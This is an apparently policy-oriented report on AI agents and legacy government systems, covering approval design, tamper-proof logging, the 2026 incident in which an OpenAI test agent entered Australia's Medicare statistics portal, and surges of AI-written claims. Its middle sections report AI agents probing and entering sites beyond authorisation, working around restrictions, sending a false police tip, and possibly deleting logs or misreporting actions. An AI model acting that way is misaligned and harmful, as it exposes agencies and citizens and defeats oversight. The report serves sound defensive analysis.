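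The agency could cut the number of reviewers to 16 by allowing 20 seconds per action, but they would hardly have time to open the letter. The log would still list each change as approved by a person. After an error, managers might blame a reviewer who had no realistic chance of spotting it.

### How well people catch automated errors

The 90% in this example may be optimistic. Each of the 143 reviewers would check 140 actions a day, of which one or two would be wrong, and people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. At that higher rate, the reviewers would miss 60 of the agency's 200 daily errors.

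A wrong suggestion can also mislead people who would have got the answer right by themselves. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

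Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, in which they gave participants the same advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no evidence that people deferred more to the algorithm. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, took place shortly after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them wary. The experiments compared two sources of advice, so they do not show how often officials would notice that the advice was wrong.

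None of these studies tested clerks who approve an agent's changes to benefit records. Spotting that "£20 a month" in a letter has become "£20 a week" on a screen is much easier than reading a mammogram, and a clerk who can see both might well catch nine in ten such errors. Other errors, such as a missed exception in the rules, would be harder to notice. In Michigan, staff let many of MiDAS's mistaken fraud findings through.

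An agency can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to the queue. Airport security software does something similar when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors over a month, their true rate would probably be between about 60% and 80%. The software must cancel any planted change that a reviewer approves. It should also plant the subtle errors that agents make, since a test with absurd amounts would overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

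The approval screen should show the relevant line of the letter next to the old and new values. Coyne's point about Horizon applies here, because a clerk who sees only the agent's summary, "income updated to £20 a week as stated in letter", has nothing to compare it with. Schmitz and colleagues recommend designing such screens with the non-technical staff who will use them, in the language of their work. The German officials they interviewed described colleagues with heavy workloads who saw overseeing imperfect software as one more burden. If an agency adds approvals to a clerk's job without removing other work, it should expect the clerk to rush them.

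### Choosing which actions need approval

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends human approval for actions where an error would be serious or hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that misreads £20 a month as £20 a week may show no sign of doubt and so not refer the case to anyone. A fixed rule that sends every reduction in an award to a clerk would still catch the case.

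The guidance also tells organisations to configure agents to stop and consult a person when they are uncertain. This usefully supplements the fixed rule, because an agent may notice something unusual that no rule covers.

To set the rules, the agencies advise classing actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A pension office might apply this as follows:

| Action | If it is wrong | Can the office reverse it? | Control |
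|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a letter | Minor confusion | A second letter can correct it | Log it and check a sample |
| Change an address | Private letters go to a stranger | The record, but not what the stranger has read | Confirm with both addresses and hold until the overnight run |
| Reduce an award | Someone may miss a rent payment | The money, but not all the consequences | A clerk's approval |
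| Give a claimant's address to someone else | Possible danger to the claimant | No | Approval by a senior official |

If 5% of the 20,000 actions needed approval, reviewers would have 1,000 to check, which is 50 hours' work, or enough for about seven people. Another three people could check a random 2% of the remaining 19,000 afterwards. At an error rate of 1%, that sample of 380 would contain about four of the 190 errors, so nearly all these lesser errors would go uncorrected unless somebody complained. The sample is meant to detect changes in the error rate. If a new model version raised it to 5%, the sample would contain about 19 errors, and the office could stop the agent the same day.

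This approach needs ten people instead of 143, but it results in roughly 190 small errors a day instead of 20 errors of all sizes. That is acceptable only if the agency has classified its actions correctly. A change of address usually looks minor, but it can endanger a claimant in hiding, so the rules need to take account of warnings on the case as well as the type of action.

The guidance suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If the agents share a model, a conventional check against the tax authority's figure would be more independent than their approval.

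### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The joint guidance recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it. It gives the hypothetical example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad access to files. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying evidence that investigators might have needed.

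An agent could also delete a log for a harmless reason, such as freeing space on a full disk. The agencies advise comparing agents' reports of their actions with the system's own logs. Models can misreport their actions and sometimes evade monitoring software, so an agent's report should never be the only record of its work.

### What an old system can support

Some of these safeguards already exist in old systems. Many require a second official to approve a large payment, and an agency can keep that step when an AI agent prepares the payment. The overnight queue gives clerks time to respond to alerts. Nightly totals can show whether every change the interface layer sent has arrived, but not whether each one was correct.

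An old program will probably not store the letter, the model version or the name of the person who opened the case. The interface layer can save these and hold a change until a clerk approves it. It should send each log entry immediately to a separate server, using a login that can add entries but not edit or delete them. The server can also compute a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. The old system's own log is harder to protect because the service account may have permission to change it. Copying that log elsewhere every hour would limit the loss.

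An agent that works through the clerks' screens has no interface layer, so the agency would have to record the agent's screens and keystrokes with separate software. The record would be accurate, but an investigator might have to watch several minutes of video to find one wrong digit. Approval is awkward too, because the recording software would have to recognise when the agent is about to press Enter and stop it.

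The agency must also decide whether the agents should keep working when logging fails. If the agents work a seven-hour day and the log server is down for one of those hours, about 2,900 actions will have no adequate record. Stopping the agents for that hour would delay those cases, but on a system that updates overnight, most of the changes could still be ready for the 2 a.m. run.

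## AI agents that reach public systems from outside

The permissions, approvals and logs described so far work only on agents that an agency runs. When somebody else's agent visits a public website, the agency sees only the incoming requests and often can't tell whether they come from a person, a citizen's AI assistant or an agent that has strayed from its task. The best-documented case of a stray agent involves an Australian website for health statistics.

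### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test in which an unreleased model had to find figures on Australian medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to Parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where anyone can produce reports on the use and cost of publicly funded health care. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, runs the site.

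| Australian date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
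| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public |

Most reports date the access to 18 June and OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August, using United States dates. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days before OpenAI noticed the access and another 30 before it told Australia, or 84 in all. That total runs from an American date to an Australian one, so the real interval was about a day shorter. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dates the access to 18 July, almost certainly by mistake, since the other accounts give June.

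OpenAI sent its warning to an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to see the message. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after it arrived. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

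The delay left the vulnerability open for almost three months. Anyone else who found it in that time could have used it, and Services Australia had no reason to look for it. Albanese said the government's inquiry would also examine why Australia's security agencies had not detected the access.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

The government and OpenAI have given different accounts of what the agent did. Martin (2026) gives a third account in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, an article for the news site The Record that examined archived copies of the portal's code.

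| | Government | OpenAI | Archived code |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent got in | It found a way round blocks that had repeatedly refused its requests | It used a vulnerability and needed no account or password | The code sent visitors to an address that required no login |
| What it read | Public and non-public files | Aggregate statistics, file names, and parts of program files and settings | The code itself may have published the file names |
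| What it wrote | Files on an internal server | A small test file | Perhaps only chart images, which the portal created whenever a visitor asked for a chart |
| Patient records | No evidence of access | No evidence of access | No evidence either way |

Everyone agrees that the agent reached the portal without a password while looking for spending figures. The government and OpenAI also agree that it went further than it should have. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the company's models accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

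The archived code shows that the portal had needed no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but it also let guests in automatically. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the reporter it was still unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. He suggested that the agent may just have gone where the site sent it.

The code is good evidence of what any visitor could do, but not of what the agent did. The article also appeared two months before Parliament received the documents. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI reported a security vulnerability and said its model had read internal program files and created a test file. Services Australia's own testers then confirmed the vulnerability. Open guest access explains why the agent needed no password, but not how it could read those files or create one. Most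 likely, the agent got in through public access and then did things the site's owners had never meant a guest to do.

The government has not said which files it counts as non-public or whether any control protected them. Albanese spoke of "files", while OpenAI admitted to one, and chart images could account for the difference. As of late September neither side had released the agent's activity logs, which would probably settle the matter. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the agent's action to climbing a fence that was not very high, and said the information was not particularly sensitive and had since been made public.

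Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that the portal's address still carried the name of the Department of Human Services, which became Services Australia in February 2020. This doesn't prove that the site was neglected, but agencies should test any site that still carries a former agency's name. They should also test older sites that have been given a modern login page, because staff may assume that the older routes into the site are closed. Testing the site as an anonymous visitor would show whether they are. Services Australia has since closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

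### Other government sites

OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing old tests, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The review, which covers billions of runs going back to November 2025, has also found other cases. Separately, the research lab Transluce used public records to trace probes of several sites in May and June to groups of agents that others had already linked to OpenAI. The agents used real attack techniques, although their tasks were ordinary searches for data. OpenAI said that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

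Press reports have often grouped these cases together, but an attempt to get into a system and an actual entry have very different consequences.

| Site | Company | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | The agent read non-public files and created at least one | Completed access |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | OpenAI | The agent sought non-public data | Failed attempt |
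| US federal agencies, including the Commerce Department | OpenAI | Agents probed the sites | Attempts, with no confirmed access |
| University of New Mexico's digital library | OpenAI, according to Transluce | Agents probed the site | Unclear |
| New South Wales national parks service | OpenAI | The company disclosed an incident | Unclear |
| Philadelphia police tip form | Anthropic | The agent sent a false tip about a homicide | Completed, through a public form |

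In July 2026, during a test, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted an invented tip through a Philadelphia police form for information about unsolved murders. It didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to do this. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. A more believable one could have wasted days of detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

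The form worked as its designers intended, so no firewall would have stopped the tip. Like the pension office, the police have to accept information from strangers. A login would make false tips harder to send, but it would also deter witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

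Three days earlier, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, had told the Australian inquiry that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He could not say whether customers had used the company's models to gain such access, because Anthropic keeps no data for some customers. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes Orr as saying that the company would have reported any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". The Philadelphia police waited much longer for a report, partly because Anthropic had not immediately noticed what had happened.

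These cases come mainly from companies that searched their own records, so the table can't show which company's agents misbehave most often. A developer that runs few tests, or does not search its records, would have nothing to disclose.

### A deliberate attack

The attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 was deliberate. The prime minister called it AI-enabled, which could mean anything from a criminal who used a chatbot to write a convincing email to an agent that carried out the whole intrusion. These possibilities call for different defences. It is also unknown whether legacy equipment played a part. The department uses several old systems, but until investigators establish how the attackers got in, the attack is weak evidence about the danger of old technology.

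An attack like this is harder to deal with than a stray agent, even if both use the same fault. OpenAI could stop its test, search its records, tell Services Australia where the vulnerability was and offer a briefing. An attacker offers no such help and may have left a hidden way back in, so the victim has to check every system the intruder could reach before safely turning them back on. A criminal may also want to copy personal records or keep a service offline until somebody pays, whereas an agent collecting spending figures has no further use for the site once it has them.

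When an unknown source probes a benefits website, the security team may not know at first whether the requests come from a careless test or a criminal gang. The team has to treat them as hostile, which is one reason even a failed attempt by a harmless agent costs public money.

### Lawful requests in large numbers

Agents can also strain a public service without breaking any rules. If an AI assistant makes it easy to claim a benefit or appeal a decision, more people will do it. Much of this increase is good, because many people entitled to help never apply for it. But a service with only enough staff and computers for past demand may not be able to handle the additional claims and appeals.

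Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in which this may already be happening. They looked at 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, using language models to search for candidates and people to check them. The search produced 2,288 candidate services. To be included, a case had to meet three conditions:

- There was a plausible way for AI to make requests cheaper, such as writing a complaint that someone could then submit online.
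- Official statements, actions or other good sources showed that demand had changed.
- The government body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Fewer than one in 20 candidates met all the conditions, and the third condition ruled out the most. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. The cases came from 11 jurisdictions. Courts and legal services accounted for 19, complaints to regulators for ten and benefits for nine.

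Cases in German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, rose by 55% in 2025, and some of the courts largely attributed the rise to AI-generated claims. A few submissions were more than 4,000 pages long. In Brazil, claims for disability benefit included medical certificates fabricated by AI.

The collection does not prove that AI caused these surges. Demand for public services also depends on changes in the law, the state of the economy and publicity, and several of the series began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An official who sees many long, fluent letters may blame AI for an increase that has another cause. The researchers accepted only cases that somebody had already attributed to AI, so the share of cases with such an attribution is not evidence that AI is responsible. To estimate the effect, they would need a comparison, such as similar services that AI assistants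 cannot easily use.

The same method probably misses some real cases, because staff can recognise AI's style in a long letter but not in a form with ten boxes. An increase in completed forms may therefore go unexplained. Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how common the problem is.

In 87% of the cases, people had a language model write the text and then submitted it themselves, online or by post. The researchers found no clear evidence of agents navigating government websites and submitting requests on their own on a large scale. Most of the strain so far has therefore fallen on the staff who read letters. Agents that fill in forms unaided would also strain the computers that receive those forms.

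### Why delays rise suddenly

A system can seem comfortable for years and then slow down sharply after a modest increase in traffic. The simplest model of a queue explains why. If a system can process μ requests a second and λ arrive, the mean time from arrival to completion is

W = 1/(μ − λ).

The delay depends on the spare capacity, μ − λ. As this shrinks towards zero, W grows without limit. For a system that can process ten requests a second:

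| Arrivals per second | Share of capacity in use | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 seconds |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 seconds |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5, or about 19%, quadruples the mean time. At ten or more, the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing for as long as the traffic lasts.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently at random, that processing times vary around an average in a particular way, and that a single machine handles requests one at a time. Agents may cause longer delays than the model predicts. If thousands of assistants check for a payment at nine o'clock, the requests arrive in a burst, and the delay is much longer than one would expect from the day's average.

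Retries make delays worse. In this model, about 8% of requests take longer than five seconds when 9.5 arrive each second, compared with roughly one in 22,000 when 8 arrive. If agents give up after five seconds and resend the request while the old system keeps working on the first copy, arrivals rise to about 10.3 a second, more than the system can process. The queue grows, more requests time out, and the agents send more copies. A system that was slow but working at 9.5 requests a second may become unusable even though underlying demand has not increased.

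Offices have the same problem on a longer timescale. Suppose ten clerks can handle 400 letters a day and 380 arrive. If AI assistants increase the number arriving to 440, the backlog grows by 40 a day. After 50 working days, the backlog is 2,000 letters, and a new letter waits five working days for an answer.

The office can also fall behind if letters take longer to read, even if no more arrive. If each letter takes 10% longer, the clerks can handle only about 364 a day, and the backlog grows by about 16 a day. Of the 84 cases, 76 involved longer or more complicated submissions and 50 involved more submissions, with many involving both.

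### Fees, limits and fair access

Governments can respond to a surge in requests by discouraging them or by handling more of them. Discouraging them is much quicker. An agency that already takes payments can raise a fee in weeks, while redesigning a benefits service may take years. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after officials noticed a wave of AI-generated ones. Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation.

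An application fee deters the poorest people first. Someone entitled to £5 a week would lose two weeks of the award to a £10 fee, and might decide not to apply. The same fee would hardly deter a claims company that expects to take a share of 1,000 awards. Refunding successful applicants would help a little, but they would still need the money upfront. Charging for a welfare application is also illegal in many countries.

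Rate limits, which cap the number of requests from one source, are fairer if the agency can identify the source. A limit of five submissions a month for each claimant would stop a faulty assistant from sending 200 copies of the same form, but claimants would have to prove who they are, which may be hard without a passport or a smartphone. A limit on each internet address doesn't require proof of identity, but an advice centre that helps 40 people a day over one connection would look like a misbehaving agent. The agency could set a higher limit for the centres it knows about.

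Neither measure does much to limit the length of claims. The agency could limit the number of pages, but some disability claims need 60 pages of medical evidence. It would be safer to ask for a short summary in fixed fields and let claimants attach as much evidence as they like.

Blocking all agents would shut out people who depend on them, such as a blind claimant whose assistant reads and completes the form. It also may not work, because the puzzles websites use to tell humans from software are no longer reliable.

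A surge in appeals may also be justified. Robodebt sent out hundreds of thousands of unlawful demands, and few of the people who received them had the time or knowledge to object. If they had all had AI assistants, the department would have received far more appeals, most of them correct. A fee or limit on appeals would have reduced the workload by leaving the errors in place. Before an agency suppresses appeals, it should check a random sample to see how many succeed. There is no evidence so far that AI makes claims in the German social courts more likely to succeed, but with more claims being filed, even an unchanged success rate means that more people are winning.

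While the agency decides what to do, the interface layer can protect the old system by accepting claims as they arrive, giving each one a receipt and passing them on no faster than the old system can process them. If the law treats the receipt date as the date of the claim, a long queue delays the claimant's money but does not reduce it. Request numbers would also keep retries from adding to the load. Urgent claims, such as those from people with no money for food, need a separate queue.

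Schmitz and colleagues recommend preparing for a surge by identifying the most exposed services, connecting them to a secure digital identity and finding out which limits the law allows. They expect the highest risk in services that are worth a lot of money to applicants but have been hard to use until now, such as courts and tax returns. Governments had introduced their own AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, usually for a single step such as sorting public comments. These tools add capacity quickly, but an agent that reads text from other people's agents is vulnerable to prompt injection.

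The strain has been moderate so far, and the responses seem to have worked. The larger risk may be that governments keep choosing quick remedies and make services harder to use at a time when technology could make them easier.

### Who has to report an incident

No law clearly required OpenAI to warn Services Australia. Australia's data breach scheme covers personal information whose exposure is likely to cause serious harm, so an outside agent that reads file names and aggregate statistics would probably not trigger it. The duty to report also falls mainly on the organisation that holds the information, in this case Services Australia, which could not report an intrusion it did not know about.

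Stone argues that disclosure has to be a legal duty because AI companies hold almost all the evidence. The agency's audit log may show strange requests, but only the developer knows the agent's task and whether the same agent visited other sites. OpenAI now accepts part of this argument. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting and notify affected parties immediately. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

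If agents probe thousands of sites during a large test, a separate warning for each failed request would bury the serious ones. A workable rule might require developers to report within a day or two of discovering that an agent had gained access, changed a file or made a false submission. They could list the times and addresses of failed attempts in a monthly report, which security teams could compare with their own logs. The deadline also has to account for slow discovery. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare access, and a deadline that runs only from discovery would reward developers for monitoring their tests badly.

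The warning also has to reach somebody. Services Australia's public inbox was a reasonable place for a stranger to report a fault, but a company with staff and lobbyists in Australia could have telephoned. Agencies can help by publishing an emergency contact that someone monitors at night and at weekends.

### Who pays, and what the law may require

Even after a harmless intrusion, security staff have to find out what happened, fix the fault and check whether anyone else used it. Stone asked officials how much staff time the Medicare incident had taken and how much work it had delayed, and nobody could tell him. OpenAI has put the cost of its own review at more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. An agency that wants compensation will need comparable figures, so it should record hours and contractors' bills from the first day.

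It also needs someone to claim from. Blycha and colleagues point out that today's technical standards can show that an agent had permission to connect, but not which person or company is legally responsible for it. The Medicare case is unusually easy, because OpenAI built the model, ran the test and admitted what happened. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a pensioner used one company's assistant, built on a second company's model, and it sent the pension office 500 false claims. The pensioner would have started it, but she could not have predicted or prevented the fault.

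In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, rejecting the idea that the software itself was to blame. The case concerned the airline's own customer and website, so it does not settle what a developer owes to a government when the developer's agent enters a government site uninvited.

One option is strict liability, under which whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it causes, even if they weren't careless. Agencies would then not have to prove fault using evidence that the developer holds. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies might be unable to manage or insure this risk unless they can trace what their agents do. Strict liability could also make the pensioner liable for the 500 claims, if the law treats the person who starts an agent as its deployer. A fairer rule would hold the company that supplies the assistant liable,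 unless the pensioner meant to deceive the office.

The same paper proposes a public register that links every agent to a responsible person or company. An agency could then admit only registered agents. This might work well for citizens' assistants, which have good reason to identify themselves. It would not have kept the OpenAI agent out of the Medicare portal, because that site admitted anonymous visitors and the agent was not supposed to be there.

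The Australian government set up a task force after the Medicare incident, and Albanese said its inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that AI laws planned for 2027 may make reporting breaches compulsory. By November the plans included a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Carly Kind, the Australian privacy commissioner, cautions that companies calling for new rules have often overlooked those that already apply to them, including rules on cyber security.

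The main legal test in the United States so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. It alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety. The suit cites several alleged attacks by OpenAI's agents, including the one on Hugging Face. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If California wins, the judgment could set a standard of care for testing such models, but a deadline for notifying affected agencies would probably still require legislation.

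Criminal law is poorly suited to these cases. The main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally gain access without authorisation. Whoever attacked the Department for Work and Pensions presumably meant to, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agent to enter the Medicare portal. A prosecutor would have to show that a person, rather than a model, had the necessary intent.

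## Whether to connect now, replace first or keep agents out

An agency that runs benefits on a forty-year-old system can connect an agent to it now, replace the system first, or keep agents away from it. It can also combine these choices, for example by keeping agents out of payment records while trying one on incoming letters.

### Connecting now

Waiting also harms people. Suppose a pension office receives 400 letters a day and its remaining clerks can process 360, so the backlog grows by 40 a day. If an agent drafted the replies and this cut the clerks' time per letter by 15%, including the time to check each draft, they could process about 423 a day and clear a backlog of 2,000 letters in about 17 weeks. A new computer system that arrives in five years would be too late to help the people who wrote those letters.

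Staff cuts strengthen the argument. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person in the loop for AI tasks "untenable" because the department no longer has the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wants agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of the network. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event in favour of keeping people involved.

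A staff shortage is a good reason to give clerks an agent's help, but someone still needs to check the agent's work, because an understaffed office is slow to notice mistakes. In the pension example, the whole gain comes from the agent's drafts, so it doesn't need permission to change any records.

### Replacing the system first

A new system could have narrow access roles, a description of every field, a place to store request numbers and a log that records the person responsible for each change. An agency connecting an agent to it would not need an interface layer to provide these features.

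Replacing legacy systems before connecting agents is slow. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), which identified the 11 US federal systems most in need of modernisation, also followed up on a 2019 list of ten. Agencies had finished modernising three of those ten by February 2025. They planned to finish four more in the next few years and two in five years or more, and the last had no completion date.

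Most systems on the newer list also lacked a complete plan, meaning one with milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what happens to the old system. Only three of the 11 had one: those at Homeland Security (due in September 2026), the Interior (August 2027) and the Environmental Protection Agency (December 2028). Agriculture had set a date of 2031 and Transportation 2030, but neither had described the work needed. Defense and Energy had no plan at all. Four of the 11 had already been on the 2019 list.

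For some agencies, "replace first" would mean no agent until the 2030s. A replacement can also be unsound, as Phoenix and MiDAS were. GAO warns that incomplete modernisation plans make cost overruns, delays and failure more likely, yet seven of the systems without complete plans were reportedly being modernised anyway.

### Keeping agents out

An agency that refuses agents creates no new login to misuse and no agent that a hostile letter could manipulate. It can reverse that decision later, but if it connects an agent and a claimant's address leaks, it can't take the address back. Refusing also avoids relying on tests that may not work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that weaknesses in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

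Simpler remedies may also achieve much of what an agent would. The joint guidance recommends that organisations consider the full range of solutions for repetitive work, including cutting out low-value processes. For example, an agent could retype Pension Credit applications faster than caseworkers do, but a conventional program could make the retyping unnecessary by copying each box of the online form into the right field, with no model to misread anything. However, Rystrøm and colleagues point out that although hand-coded rules are traceable, thousands of them can interact in ways nobody can follow.

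If an agency keeps agents out, it still pays to maintain the old system, its experts still retire, and outsiders can still attack the system. A ban on the agency's own agents would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal. In Information Age, Ullah argues that governments need to know where their legacy systems are, which ones lack support, what data they contain and whether they are exposed to the internet. An agency needs that inventory just as much if it keeps agents out.

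A permanent ban on agents for every task is hard to justify, but a temporary one can make sense, for example until the pension office knows which income figures are weekly and which are monthly.

### What governments advise and what they require

The joint guidance is the most cautious of the official documents, limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It tells organisations that, until security practices and standards mature, they should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. It also recommends phased deployment, in which an agent gains access and independence step by step and loses them after failures.

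These recommendations are hard to combine in a benefits office, where an agent that gains access in steps soon reaches sensitive records. The guidance gives no test for when that becomes acceptable. It is most naturally read as limiting the phases to low-risk work for now. Some readers may miss this restriction because the announcement from CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency that helped write the guidance, mentions the warning against broad access but not the limit to low-risk tasks.

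The guidance is not binding. The rules that do bind agencies vary in strictness, and most cover AI in general rather than agents specifically.

| | Binding on agencies | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Tests, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and appeals for high-impact AI | Joint guidance |
| United Kingdom | Public records of algorithmic tools, and data protection law | AI Playbook, technical guides and joint guidance |
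| Australia | Register, accountable owner and impact assessment for each use covered by the policy | Standard for agents and joint guidance |

The main American rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It urges agencies to adopt AI quickly, but sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't follow these practices. AI that cuts a benefit would almost certainly count as high-impact, even if a clerk approved each cut.

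The rules have exceptions. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, but the agency must still apply them where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A manager with a large backlog might well argue that testing was such an impediment. The agency would have to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary.

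Much also depends on how agencies read "high-impact". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the federal personnel agency considers AI that helps evaluate job applicants unlikely to count as high-impact. A pension office could try to argue the same for AI that processes changes of address, because an address doesn't affect the award.

In Britain, the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* describes the AI Playbook as guidance, with ten principles for civil servants. *The guidance landscape*, by the supplier Version 1, identifies one firm obligation: central departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Publishing a record discloses that a tool exists but doesn't limit what the tool may do. Data protection law goes further by entitling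 people to human review of significant decisions made solely by software.

Australia's binding rules are in the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), issued by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on IT. The policy covers most Commonwealth bodies outside defence and intelligence. The first of its new requirements began on 15 June 2026, and the rest take effect in December (DTA, 2026). The DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* requires a board or senior executive to govern any use that an agency rates as high-risk, and requires the agency to review that use at least every 12 months.

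Australia also has a standard written for agents, though it is unclear whether it is binding. The DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* describes itself as best practice guidance, but agencies are "expected to apply" it and many of its criteria begin with "Agencies must". One criterion requires agencies to evaluate and assign human accountability for decisions that result from agents.

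### A staged introduction at a pension office

Suppose the pension office tries an agent on letters that report a change of address or income. It could widen the agent's access in five stages.

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends it back |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy with invented records | No action outside the open case in 3,000 varied trials; staff can restore the copy | Any such action: redesign the tools |
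| Reading real records | Ten weeks of results compared with clerks' decisions; every field it uses has a description | It opens an unrelated record, or its queries slow the clerks' system |
| Drafting for staff | Measured time savings; clerks catch most planted errors | A draft changes a record or closes a case |
| Making changes that a clerk approves | Three months of matching nightly totals; a successful repair exercise | A duplicate or unapproved change |
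| Limited unattended changes of address | Continued samples within the agreed error rate | Errors above that rate, or a change of model or tools |

The office should set the figures before it starts, because managers with a growing backlog will be tempted to accept whatever result they get. Three thousand trials without a failure would suggest a failure rate below about one in 1,000, provided the trials resemble real work. The DTA wants agencies to test whether an agent picks the right tool and passes it accurate values, as well as whether it finishes the task. An agent could reach the right address after trying two wrong accounts, and checking only the final record would not reveal that.

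At the second stage, the agent reads each letter and proposes a change that nobody acts on. Clerks handle the same letters without seeing the proposals. When a proposal differs from what the clerk did, an experienced colleague decides which was right, since some of the mistakes will be the clerks'. The DTA would require an agency to confirm that its data were good enough for the agent's level of independence before moving past early experiments.

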